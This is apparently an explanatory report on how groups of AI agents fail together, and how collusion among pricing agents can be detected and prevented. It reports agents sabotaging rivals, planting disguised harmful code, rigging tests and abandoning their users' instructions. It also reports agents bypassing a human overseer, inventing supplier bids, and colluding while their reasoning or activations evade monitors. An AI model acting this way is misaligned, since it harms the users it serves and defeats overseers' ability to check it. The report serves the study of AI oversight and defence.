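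With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They became increasingly aggressive in protecting their own work and sabotaging the other agents' work. Some disabled the other agents' accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing versions, or planted harmful code disguised as another agent's.

Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and others when all three agreed to a truce. Many of the agents that agreed to a truce apologised in written notes, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

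The 98% covers only how the conflict ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access. On a real system, the fighting could have interrupted the service or destroyed work before the truce.

Agents can also fail their users by agreeing to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the Go and TypeScript agents gave it control of the backend and abandoned their users' instructions.

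The three users could not all get what they had asked for, and the agents had no authority to choose among them. A user might want Go because the staff already know it, regardless of speed tests. The agents that stopped and asked a human served their users better than those that decided themselves.

A firm that runs all three agents could prevent the conflict by comparing their instructions first. If the agents belong to different organisations, perhaps nobody can see all the instructions.

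### When reactions change the signal

Agents can cause problems for each other even when their instructions are compatible. This can happen in a feedback loop, where agents respond to a signal, their responses change it, and they then respond to the change. Expired server leases set off such a loop in the AWS outage.

The best-known case in finance is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which happened long before language-model agents existed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* describes US share indices suddenly falling 9%, which erased more than a trillion dollars within 30 minutes.

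WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises two US regulators' account of the crash. A trader wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index to protect against losses, and used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

Much of the trading volume that day came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, so the contracts changed hands without finding lasting buyers. According to the official account, the selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. High volume usually suggests that there are plenty of buyers, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' warning that it is not a reliable sign of liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price).

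A simplified calculation shows how strong such a loop can be. Let B be the volume from everyone else's trading each minute, and suppose each contract the program sells changes hands m times within that minute:

next minute's volume = B + 0.09 × m × last minute's volume

If m is 5, volume settles at B/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times B, and the program sells about 1.8 times as fast. If m is above 11, volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. A loop can therefore make a sale much more disruptive even when volume settles.

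Accounts differ on how much of the crash this loop explains. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, says there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had already made the market nervous and buyers scarce. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined individual transactions and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This does not rule out a feedback loop, since programs following their usual rules can still pass contracts around and inflate the volume.

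Language models could strengthen such loops if many traders rely on them and the models interpret news similarly. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models asked separately for trading signals tend to agree. It also cites a study that found more one-sided trading in hard-to-analyse companies after ChatGPT's launch. That increase is consistent with this explanation but could have other causes.

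### Does a group inherit its members' safety?

Developers mostly test the safety of one agent at a time. Suppose a test finds that an agent misbehaves in 1% of situations. Among 100 independent agents, about one will be misbehaving at any moment. If 100 copies face the same situation and respond alike, usually none will misbehave, but 1% of the time all of them will. Anderson argues that AI companies underestimate this risk, because many agents may work in the same codebase, where a single feature could cause all of them to misbehave.

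Agents can also behave worse because of how they expect others to act. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let humans correct it or shut it down. In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or cancel its action. An agent that is unsure whether its action is useful often gains by waiting, because the human will probably stop the action if it is harmful. Suppose the agent expects a benefit of μ, with a standard deviation of σ. It will wait if

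|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

where β measures how prone the human is to error.

In the example, two agents, A and B, each control an advertisement, and a marketing manager can stop either ad. If both ads run, they share a budget, so the firm earns 40% of what A's ad would have earned alone plus 60% of what B's would have. Both agents want the firm to profit, but each expects its own ad to earn 0.48 alone and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ and β both at 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone. The table shows what A expects the firm to earn.

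| A's choice | B cancels its ad | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Launch** | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| **Wait** | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| **Cancel** | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

A waits only if B has cancelled. Otherwise, waiting would let the manager run B's ad alone, which A expects to lose money. B also prefers to launch if A does, so the only pure equilibrium (one where neither agent chooses at random) is for both to bypass the manager and launch. Yet both agents expect to do better if both wait (0.39 by A's estimate and 0.40 by B's) than if both launch (−0.10 and 0.10).

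Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigible agents stay corrigible together if the effects of their actions simply add up. The ads break this condition because they share a budget. The failure in the example depends on an unreliable manager, since waiting would always be at least as good as launching if the manager never made mistakes. The agents in the example were also only barely willing to wait when alone. The analysis mainly covers two agents with one overseer, and the agents cannot talk to each other, so it shows that safe agents can form an unsafe group but not how often they do.

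*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks where the most profitable answer was unethical. Ten were consulting assignments based on real US enforcement cases. In one, the task was to raise a bank's profits, and the real case involved a lender that had discriminated. The other two tasks called for programs, one to recommend news and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

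Teams built on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, the researchers scored ethics against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. People who rated 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing their origin gave the teams' work an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but refusals accounted for only about a fifth of the difference in the researchers' own scores.

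The teams neglected ethics when they divided the work. An agent assigned only financial projections did not ask whether the whole plan was legal or harmful. When agents with broader roles objected, others ignored them and stopped emailing them. In one news run, an agent proposed a strategy that promoted as much misinformation as possible, and a colleague approved it even though it had written a more balanced program itself. As with the hidden facts, some agents had the information needed for a better decision, but it did not affect what the group did.

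The gap did not appear consistently with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to work in a team.

### Do newer models coordinate better?

Newer Claude models were better at spotting the lying scout and at ending the fight over the backend. Sonnet 5 also left less code unmerged than older models that edited the same files. The teams Shen and colleagues studied also improved, though not on every task. The table shows how far a team's ethics score fell below a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

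| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, and the gap between the two stayed the same. Better training of individual agents can therefore make a team safer without making it as safe as its members are alone.

Progress on hidden facts is less steady. Mythos 5 did far better than the other Claude models. But Li and colleagues found that versions of GPT-5, which reasoned well alone, were not substantially better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Anthropic also cautions that more capable agents can use force against each other sooner, as happened in the Mythos lockouts.

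There is little sign that newer models act less alike. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, more accurate models shared more errors, and recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 still crowded onto one server when another was free. An operator who upgrades every agent to the same better model may see fewer conflicts and fewer mistakes, but all the agents are likely to make the remaining mistakes together.

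## How can collusion be detected?

Copies of one model that crowd onto the same server may also settle on the same price, with no collusion involved. Suppose four shops sell identical headphones online, and each lets its own copy of a model set the price every day. The agents cannot message each other, and all four have charged 50 for three months. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Shared costs.** The wholesaler charges every shop 48, and competition has pushed the price down almost to that.
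- **A shared habit.** The headphones cost 25, and every copy doubles its cost without looking at the other shops.
- **Poor learning.** A price cut would pay, but no agent has tried one.
- **Collusion.** The agents keep to 50 because the others would punish a cut.

The price alone fits all of them, so an auditor needs other evidence.

### Screening market prices

A screen is a statistical test that checks price records for patterns typical of cartels. Some screens flag sellers whose prices move together. Others flag prices that vary unusually little, because cartel members avoid changes that their partners might mistake for cheating. A break in the price series, such as a sudden rise that costs don't explain, may mark the start of a cartel. Screens need only prices, which are often public, but they are more reliable with data on costs and sales.

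All three patterns can have innocent causes. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district that all charge more during the week, when demand is higher. Copies of one model may pick the same round number and stay there. A break may appear because several shops switched to a new model in the same week.

Even a good screen produces many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and a screen flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It then flags 16 collusive markets and 49 competitive ones, so about three in four alarms are false.

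Prices also move together when sellers only maximise their current profit. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in Calvano's simulated market, such a seller cuts its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for every 1 its rival cuts. They also found that an agent instructed to consider only the current period, which has no reason to punish anyone, showed the same correlation that Fish and colleagues had read as a sign of punishment. If a cartel's prices never move, there is no correlation to find.

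### Forcing one agent to undercut

A more direct test is to force one agent to undercut its rivals, see whether they punish it, and check whether prices then recover. Calvano and colleagues did this with Q-learning programs, and the electricity-market tests used a similar method. Two runs with language models can differ by chance even if no agent undercuts.

Tran and Yu copy a running market, including the agents' notes and the random numbers that determine their answers. They force a price cut in one copy and leave the other unchanged. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1, which means it fully matched the cut. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is larger than a seller maximising current profit would make and the cut is unprofitable.

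They applied the test in Calvano's pricing game and in a trading game where two traders privately know what an asset is worth and large orders move the price against them. Each trader would earn more if both placed smaller orders. A cartel can last in this game only if traders respond to a rival's larger order by placing larger orders themselves.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, to set prices. The table shows how the trained model behaved when paired with a copy of itself.

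| Rival during training | Price | Profit, relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Cost plus half a unit, near competitive | About the same | None | Unclear |
| One that copied its last price | Twice its cost, just above monopoly | 1.50 times | None | Yes |
| One that kept undercutting | Twice its cost, just above monopoly | 1.49 times | Full match | No |

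The last two pairs look identical in any price record, but only the last pair punishes undercutting. The rival that copied prices never cut its price first, so the agent trained against it learned not to undercut but never learned to respond to a price cut. The agent trained against the undercutting rival learned to match cuts because matching was profitable. When that agent was paired with a copy of itself, matching made undercutting unprofitable, even though the training had never rewarded a cartel.

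This enforcement was weak. It appeared in only four of nine training runs and was narrow in two of them. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Even where copies matched price cuts, a cut of up to 5% was profitable.

A price war would have deterred the rival from undercutting the agents, but they started one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of these responses with a price war during training, the agents in all four runs learned to start one themselves. In three of the runs, they later did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it. Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

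In the trading game, Qwen3-0.6B reached cartel-like profits by always ordering exactly the asset's value, without reacting to its rival. Q-learning programs also traded almost as little as a cartel would, but they did not punish larger orders. They had stopped placing large orders because random price movements made those orders look bad during training.

Models without special training rarely punished either. None of the traders did so unless told to, and only one of the nine pricing agents did, GPT-5.2. It matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It is classed as a punisher because of the size of its response, since the test could not establish that undercutting it loses money. When the researchers multiplied all amounts by ten, as if switching to a currency worth a tenth as much, most of the other pricing agents raised their prices by more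 or less than a factor of ten. A seller that worked out its best price would have charged exactly ten times as much.

The study covers small trained models and two simple markets, so it doesn't show that stronger agents rarely collude. Testing a one-period price cut would also miss agents that punish only large or repeated cuts. The largest practical obstacle is that an auditor must be able to copy the agents and their market. Otherwise the auditor has to build a replica or compare price cuts across similar real markets, which gives less precise results.

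### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that needs data from only one seller. It estimates calibrated regret, the quantity that no-swap-regret algorithms drive towards zero. If a seller with unit cost c had charged q whenever it charged p, it would have gained

(q − c) × sales at q − (p − c) × sales at p

in each of those periods. Calibrated regret uses the best replacement for every price the seller charged and averages the gains over all periods. It takes the rivals' actual prices as given, so a seller can't justify a high price by saying that its rivals would have retaliated.

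Suppose a headphone shop buys each pair for 25 and sells 40 pairs a day at a price of 50, but would have sold 80 a day at a price of 40. Its profit is 40 × 25 = 1,000 a day and could have been 80 × 15 = 1,200, so its regret is 200 a day.

The auditor can observe sales only at the price the shop charged. The audit therefore requires the pricing program to choose its price partly at random and to log the price, the sales and the probability of each price it might have charged. If the program charged 40 on a random 5% of days, the auditor counts each of those days 20 times to estimate what the shop would have sold by charging 40 every day.

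The original test requires the program to try every price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement because a seller may have innocent reasons to avoid some prices. For prices the seller never tried, the refined test assumes the highest regret that the data allow. A seller that never varies its price will therefore find it hard to prove its innocence.

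Hartline and colleagues describe how a seller can keep prices high and still pass the audit, either by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less or by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. If the headphone shop's cost were 30, it would earn 800 a day at either price and have no regret. An auditor who knows only that the cost lies between 20 and 32 must therefore pass the shop. The refined study also found that Q-learning programs that had reached high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs precisely but passed when the range of possible costs was too wide.

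The audit can also fail sellers that are not colluding, because a shop that simply overlooks a profitable price cut also has high regret. High regret means that a seller responded poorly to the prices it faced. Finding out whether its rivals would have punished a price cut requires testing how they react to one. COLOSSEUM's measure for teams also uses regret, but it compares agents inside a coalition with those outside it.

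### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they choose a price. Reading it would be an easier way for an auditor to look for collusion, but the reasoning may not describe what drives the prices.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) measured whether what agents say about their pricing is faithful, testing nine models in markets with two sellers and eight of those models in markets with three. An agent is structurally faithful if the causes it mentions, such as its rival's price, match the statistical links in the market data. It is faithful in intent if it describes its plans as cooperative or competitive and also prices that way.

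The table shows the four models that kept profits above the competitive level with two sellers. The collusion score is Calvano's index. Structural faithfulness and the intent gap both run from 0 to 1, and a lower intent gap means that words and prices agree more closely.

| Model | Collusion score | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
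| GPT-5 | 56% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 0.89 | 0.23 |

Across the nine models, there was no significant relationship between collusion and structural faithfulness. GPT-5 had the highest structural faithfulness and still priced well above the competitive level. Sonnet 4.5 came close to a full monopoly while describing its cooperative intentions fairly accurately. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a model is colluding from how faithful its reasoning is.

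Sonnet's low structural score may also be a poor measure of its honesty. In a three-seller example, Sonnet settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. When prices hardly move, statistical tests can't detect that one responds to another, even if the agent describes its reasoning correctly.

Lee and Park conclude that monitoring agents' reasoning is not enough on its own. Their results support this, but they did not test how many cartels a monitor would catch by looking for cooperative plans. Such a monitor would have missed Mistral 7B, because the open models never used cooperative language, though it might well have caught the Claude agents.

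A monitor would also raise false alarms, since agents write about things they don't do. In Tran and Yu's pricing tests, some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their answers, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Agents can hide signals in ordinary-looking messages, so a harmless-looking transcript doesn't prove that they didn't coordinate.

### Probing a model's internal activity

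If an agent's words are unreliable, an auditor can look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in these activations. They usually evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random collusive case a higher score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

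In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to steer the vote. The probes scored 1.00 on similar committees. On unfamiliar tasks, such as reviewing code or framing news, the best method caught 38% of the collusion with false alarms limited to 1% of honest cases.

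The probes may also have reached their near-perfect scores by detecting the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself, since every colluder in those tests had received that instruction and no honest agent had. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) added agents that received the same instruction plus a note saying they had decided to refuse.

| Probe, asked to tell colluders from refusers | AUROC |
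|---|---|
| Trained by Rose and colleagues' method | 0.46 |
| Also trained on refusers | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 |
| Trained on agents that chose freely, with the same text removed | 0.73 |

The last result suggests that activations contain some trace of the decision itself. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the best version of that probe detected only 45% of attempts, even with the instruction in place.

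A probe for collusive goals can be useful even when the auditor cannot see where the goal came from. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents, so that no instruction mentioned it. Their probe distinguished these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups at the alarm threshold set in earlier tests, so an operator would have to recalibrate it.

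Probes do worst when nobody has told or trained the agents to collude. Both groups tried the code-checking task in which agents could not send each other their complete logs. Three of Rose and colleagues' five methods scored about 0.5, and the best scored 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a simple classifier that counted words in the messages scored 0.89, because the agents discussed the shortcut openly. In Rose and colleagues' study, by contrast, the agents' explanations of their verdicts showed signs of collusion in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds. A text monitor may therefore need to read the agents' messages to each other as well as their explanations.

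Probes also require access to the internals of every agent's model. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have this access, and a regulator would need the developer's help to get it.

### The four headphone shops

An auditor of the headphone market would start with the shops' invoices. Suppose they show a cost of 25. That rules out the explanation that the price of 50 is close to cost. The price records are little help in choosing among the three other explanations, because a constant price fits them all equally well. The sales logs can't show which is right either, because no shop has ever tried another price.

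Now suppose one shop agrees to charge 40 on a few random days and let its agent set the price again afterwards. On each of those days it sells 80 pairs and earns 1,200, which is 200 more than usual. For the three days after each cut, all four shops charge 40 and sell 45 pairs each per day, and then they return to 50. The shop earns 45 × 15 = 675 on each of those three days, or 325 less than usual, so each cut costs it 3 × 325 − 200 = 775 overall.

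The agents therefore punish undercutting and return to the high price, as Harrington's definition of collusion requires. Poor learning no longer explains why they avoid price cuts, because the cuts are unprofitable once they are punished. The return to 50 also suggests collusion, since an agent maximizing only each day's profit would not have gone back to a price that its rivals could profitably undercut.

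The auditor still doesn't know where this behaviour came from. The agents may have learned it from each other, picked it up in training or followed an instruction about matching competitors. Reading their instructions would confirm or rule out the last possibility. The agents' reasoning may not distinguish between the other two, because an agent could write "I matched the lower price to stay competitive" in either case. A probe trained on agents that were instructed to collude would be little help if these agents never received such instructions.

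It is also unclear whether the punishment keeps the price at 50. Each copy might charge double its cost anyway and match price cuts only when they happen. The auditor could test this by running copies of the agents without showing them the other shops' prices. If they still charged 50, their shared habit of doubling cost would be enough to explain the price, even though the agents also punish undercutting.

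## Which rules and designs prevent collusion and failed coordination?

The remedy for high prices at the four headphone shops depends on why their agents charge 50. If each agent sets its price at twice its cost out of habit and would ignore a rival's price cut, any shop could gain by telling its agent to charge less. If the agents punish price cuts, a shop that changes only its own agent loses money. In that case, someone with influence over the whole market has to change either all the agents or what they earn by keeping prices high.

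### Warnings and training

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the agents' instructions. Garra compared a written warning with two stronger remedies, using pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents and the profit prompt from Fish's experiment. In the first remedy, the agents were warned that someone was monitoring the market. In the second, a simulated regulator deducted damages from the profits of firms that charged too much. In the third, a new seller joined the market and set random prices around the old competitive price of 1.47.

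| Remedy | Average price | Score (0% competitive, 100% monopoly) | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 8% | 3 of 7 |
| New seller | 1.33 | −37% | 0 of 7 |

The warning more than halved the score but rarely brought prices all the way down. These figures are rough because they come from one model and seven runs per remedy.

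The score of −37% with the new seller makes the effect look larger than it is. It means that the agents charged about 4% less than the competitive price. A third seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38 and shrinks the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, which the score is measured against, to about a third of its former size. More sellers and a mix of algorithms also weakened collusion in other experiments, but a regulator who wanted to use this remedy would need a real business with goods to sell.

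Developers can also change how they train the model. Anthropic left out the training it had linked to price-fixing when it made Claude Opus 4.8. That model formed fewer cartels than its predecessor, but the two also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of this training.

Opus 4.8's reasons for refusing to collude are less reassuring than the refusals, because an agent that avoids cartels for fear of getting caught could form one when it thinks nobody is watching. One agent wrote that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". According to Andon Labs, the model seemed to fear bad consequences, whereas earlier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often cited ethics.

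Opus 4.8 also earned less in the simulation, and its successors were less restrained. Andon Labs saw deceptive bargaining return with Claude Fable 5, which planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record in the simulation while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces. If the most profitable agents also behave worst, firms that choose agents by earnings will undo much of what careful training achieves.

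### Damages and enforced sanctions

Garra's damages worked through the profits that the agents saw:

profit shown = profit earned − chance of detection × overcharges built up so far

A firm that has built up 200 in overcharges and faces a 5% chance of detection loses 10 that period. Both the chance and the overcharges grow as prices rise above the competitive level. Garra took the idea from a model by Harrington, in which damages lower the price that a cartel eventually settles on but a fixed fine does not, because the fine is the same at every price.

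Nobody told the agents about the penalty, and their notes don't clearly show that they worked it out. They only saw that high prices brought low profits. The remedy is robust because it doesn't rely on an agent's willingness to obey, but the simulation made learning easy. The regulator deducted a small, predictable amount every period, while a real cartel may face one large claim years later. The simulated regulator also knew the competitive price, which a real one would have to estimate.

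In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty that the agents did know about. Two firms each chose how much of each of two products to make. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm largely leaving one product to the other. The researchers ran 90 simulations with no rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and 90 with enforced sanctions. They rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by how much the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the Nash equilibrium.

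| Rules | Average rating | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% of runs |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% |
| Enforced sanctions | 1.82 | 6% |

An ordinary program monitored the firms' public output for signs of a divided market and imposed the sanctions. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and suspended it as a last resort. Firms that went back to competing earned credits that reduced their fines. Each round, the agents read a notice that gave their current status and explained how to improve it.

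The researchers give a condition for when such a system should deter a purely selfish firm:

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

Here p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction and S is what the sanction costs the firm. If colluding brings in an extra 100 and leads to a sanction one time in four, the sanction must cost at least 400. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the agents seem to have changed their behavior mostly after a sanction, not because of the threat.

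The written ban lowered the average rating of Grok-4 Fast pairs from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of GPT-5 Mini pairs from 2.93 to 3.60. Yet in Keppo's pricing experiment, an instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5 Mini's price down almost to cost. An operator therefore can't assume a ban that works in one market will work in another, even with the same model.

Two features of the experiment may make the sanctions look more effective than they were. The program that punished the firms checked for specialisation and concentration, which the researchers also used to rate collusion, so agents could have learned to avoid those two signs without competing harder. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes work by Gallego in which agents exploited the definitions of welfare measures without improving anyone's welfare. The agents facing sanctions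 also received far more specific information than those that read only the ban. A fourth group that got the notices but paid no fines would have separated the effect of the information from the effect of the fines.

Sanctions are also the wrong remedy when the rule itself causes the problem. Cahyono's code-checking agents, for example, were required to send each other complete logs but could not.

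### Steering shoppers to the cheapest seller

An online marketplace can disrupt collusion, even without proof of it, by showing shoppers the cheapest seller first, which makes undercutting more profitable. Garra points to Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest's *Platform design when sellers use pricing algorithms* (2023) as work on this kind of remedy.

In the headphone example, where the marketplace didn't steer shoppers, a shop that cut its price from 50 to 40 for a day gained 200, then lost 325 on each of the three days when the others matched it. If the marketplace sends most shoppers to the cheapest shop, a shop that makes the same cut might sell 160 pairs that day instead of 80. It would earn 160 × 15 = 2,400, which is 1,400 more than usual. After losing 975 over the three days of punishment, it would still be 425 ahead.

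But the other agents could respond by keeping their prices low for longer. Five days of punishment would cost the shop 1,625, so the cut would again lose money. To prevent this, the marketplace could let the shop that cut first keep the top position for a few weeks unless a rival charged at least 5 less. Rivals that matched its price of 40 would then take few of its customers. Some sellers would object, though, because the marketplace would be treating shops with identical prices differently.

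The marketplace's operator may not want lower prices either. If it takes a 10% commission, it earns 800 a day when the four shops sell 160 pairs of headphones at 50 each, but only 720 when they sell 180 pairs at 40. Steering is profitable for the operator only if low prices attract enough new shoppers. Steering can also harm shoppers who care about something other than price, since the cheapest headphones may not be the ones they would have chosen.

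### Quotas, charges and graduated penalties

Whoever controls a shared resource can cap each agent's use or charge for it. In the lake simulation, a quota of 10 tons per agent would preserve the stock. A charge can protect the daily quota of web-service calls that two agents shared in the conflict table. Drawing heavily gained an agent at most 4, so any charge above 4 for heavy use makes restraint the better choice, whatever the other agent does.

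A quota limits total use but ignores differences in need, so one agent may run short while another leaves part of its share unused. For the flooded job queue, a limit of one request per second would have cut each program's traffic to a thirtieth. A charge lets the agent with the more urgent job take more, but the owner has to guess how much to charge, and the charge has no effect on an agent whose instructions don't mention cost. Both methods require the owner to know which agent is making each request, because an agent could otherwise register several identities and collect a quota for each.

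People have managed such resources for centuries, often without a government or private owner in charge. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems and looked for features shared by those that lasted. The long-lived ones had clear limits on who could use the resource and rules that suited local conditions. Users had a say in changing those rules, and the people who checked compliance answered to the users. Penalties started small and increased with repeated offences.

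Graduated penalties suit AI agents because many violations will be mistakes. A warning does little harm to an honest agent and still shows that someone is checking. The ladder of sanctions in *Institutional AI* follows the same pattern. Graduated penalties fail, however, when a single violation can destroy the resource. Five agents that each take 20 tons empty the lake in the first month, before anyone can issue a second warning, so a fishery also needs a hard limit.

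### Rules that agents write for themselves

Rehm tested Ostrom's principle that users should help change the rules in the harsher version of the lake. In this test, GovSim-SelfGovern, each agent could propose one law per round as a short Python program. A law could limit catches, fine members, move savings between them or remove a member from the group. Software tried out each law on a copy of the lake, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority applied from then on. The comparison groups could talk but not pass laws.

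The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, in 40 runs of each kind. Members whom the group removed by law do not count as starved.

| Lake | Talk only | Self-made laws |
|---|---|---|
| Can feed all five with fish to spare | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks until it can barely feed them | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks until it cannot feed them | 0% | 2.5% |

When fish were abundant, laws the agents made themselves raised survival by 22.5 points. This gain is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21). When fish were scarce, the laws had no clear benefit.

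When the lake could not feed everyone, the agents wrote laws that would have saved most of the group but voted them down. Across all three lakes, they passed 35% of proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of laws whose preview named a member to remove. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised survival on the worst lake to 15%, though the increase could be due to chance. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start raised it to 27.5%, and so did letting the agents reason for longer. All five members stayed in 10 of the 11 successful runs with the treasury, but every group that succeeded with longer reasoning had removed someone.

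Approval also depended on how the ballot presented a law. Rehm put the same removal law to a vote in two forms. It got 8% approval when the preview named the agent that would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would only take effect in a later round. Most voters mentioned the delayed removal in their explanations, so they had noticed it. An operator who lets agents write their own rules should test each rule under worse conditions than today's, because the agents may approve a rule whose harm comes later.

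### Contracts

A contract can remove the temptation to break a promise by requiring whoever breaks it to pay. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes contracts in which one agent proposes payments that depend on what each agent does, and any other agent can refuse. Once all agents accept, the payments happen automatically, but each agent can still act as it likes.

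Suppose the contract for the shared quota requires an agent that draws heavily to pay the other 5. If both draw heavily, the payments cancel out.

| With the contract | B draws modestly | B draws heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A draws modestly** | 10, 10 | 7, 9 |
| **A draws heavily** | 9, 7 | 5, 5 |

Whatever B does, A now does better by drawing modestly (10 instead of 9, or 7 instead of 5), and the same is true of B. Both have a reason to sign, because without the contract they would each end up with 5. The payment has the same effect as the owner's charge, but the money stays with the agents.

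Payments also make deals possible where one side would otherwise lose. In one of the paper's simulations, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars at a merge. For each moment of delay, the ambulance loses 100 points and a car loses 1. The cars gain nothing by giving way, but the ambulance can pay them far more than they lose by waiting and still benefit.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that selfish agents will reach the best total result if contracts can cover every situation and everyone can observe what happens. In their experiments, agents trained with contracts usually did at least as well as a single controller running all of them, provided the agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts. For each simulation, people had to design the possible contracts, such as a payment for each piece of rubbish removed from a river.

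The proof depends on one agent making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and that agent can keep the whole gain. In the shared quota, A could demand a fee of almost 5 for signing. B would accept because it would still do slightly better than without a contract. A would end up with almost 15. If several agents can make proposals, the group may no longer reach the best total.

### Mediators, reputation and repetition

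A mediator can achieve the same restraint without payments. Each agent can delegate its decision to the mediator, which publishes its plan in advance. For the quota, the mediator could draw modestly for both agents if both delegate, and heavily for an agent that delegates alone. This keeps B from exploiting A's restraint. If A delegates, B gets 10 by delegating too and at most 5 by acting alone.

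*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared these methods in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. It paired six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in every combination. The agents proposed and voted on their own contracts and mediators. In the table, 0% is what agents would earn if nobody cooperated, and 100% is what they would earn if everybody did.

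| Method | Mixed group of models | After users switch to the models that earn most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation (new partners, with a record of past choices) | 23% to 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

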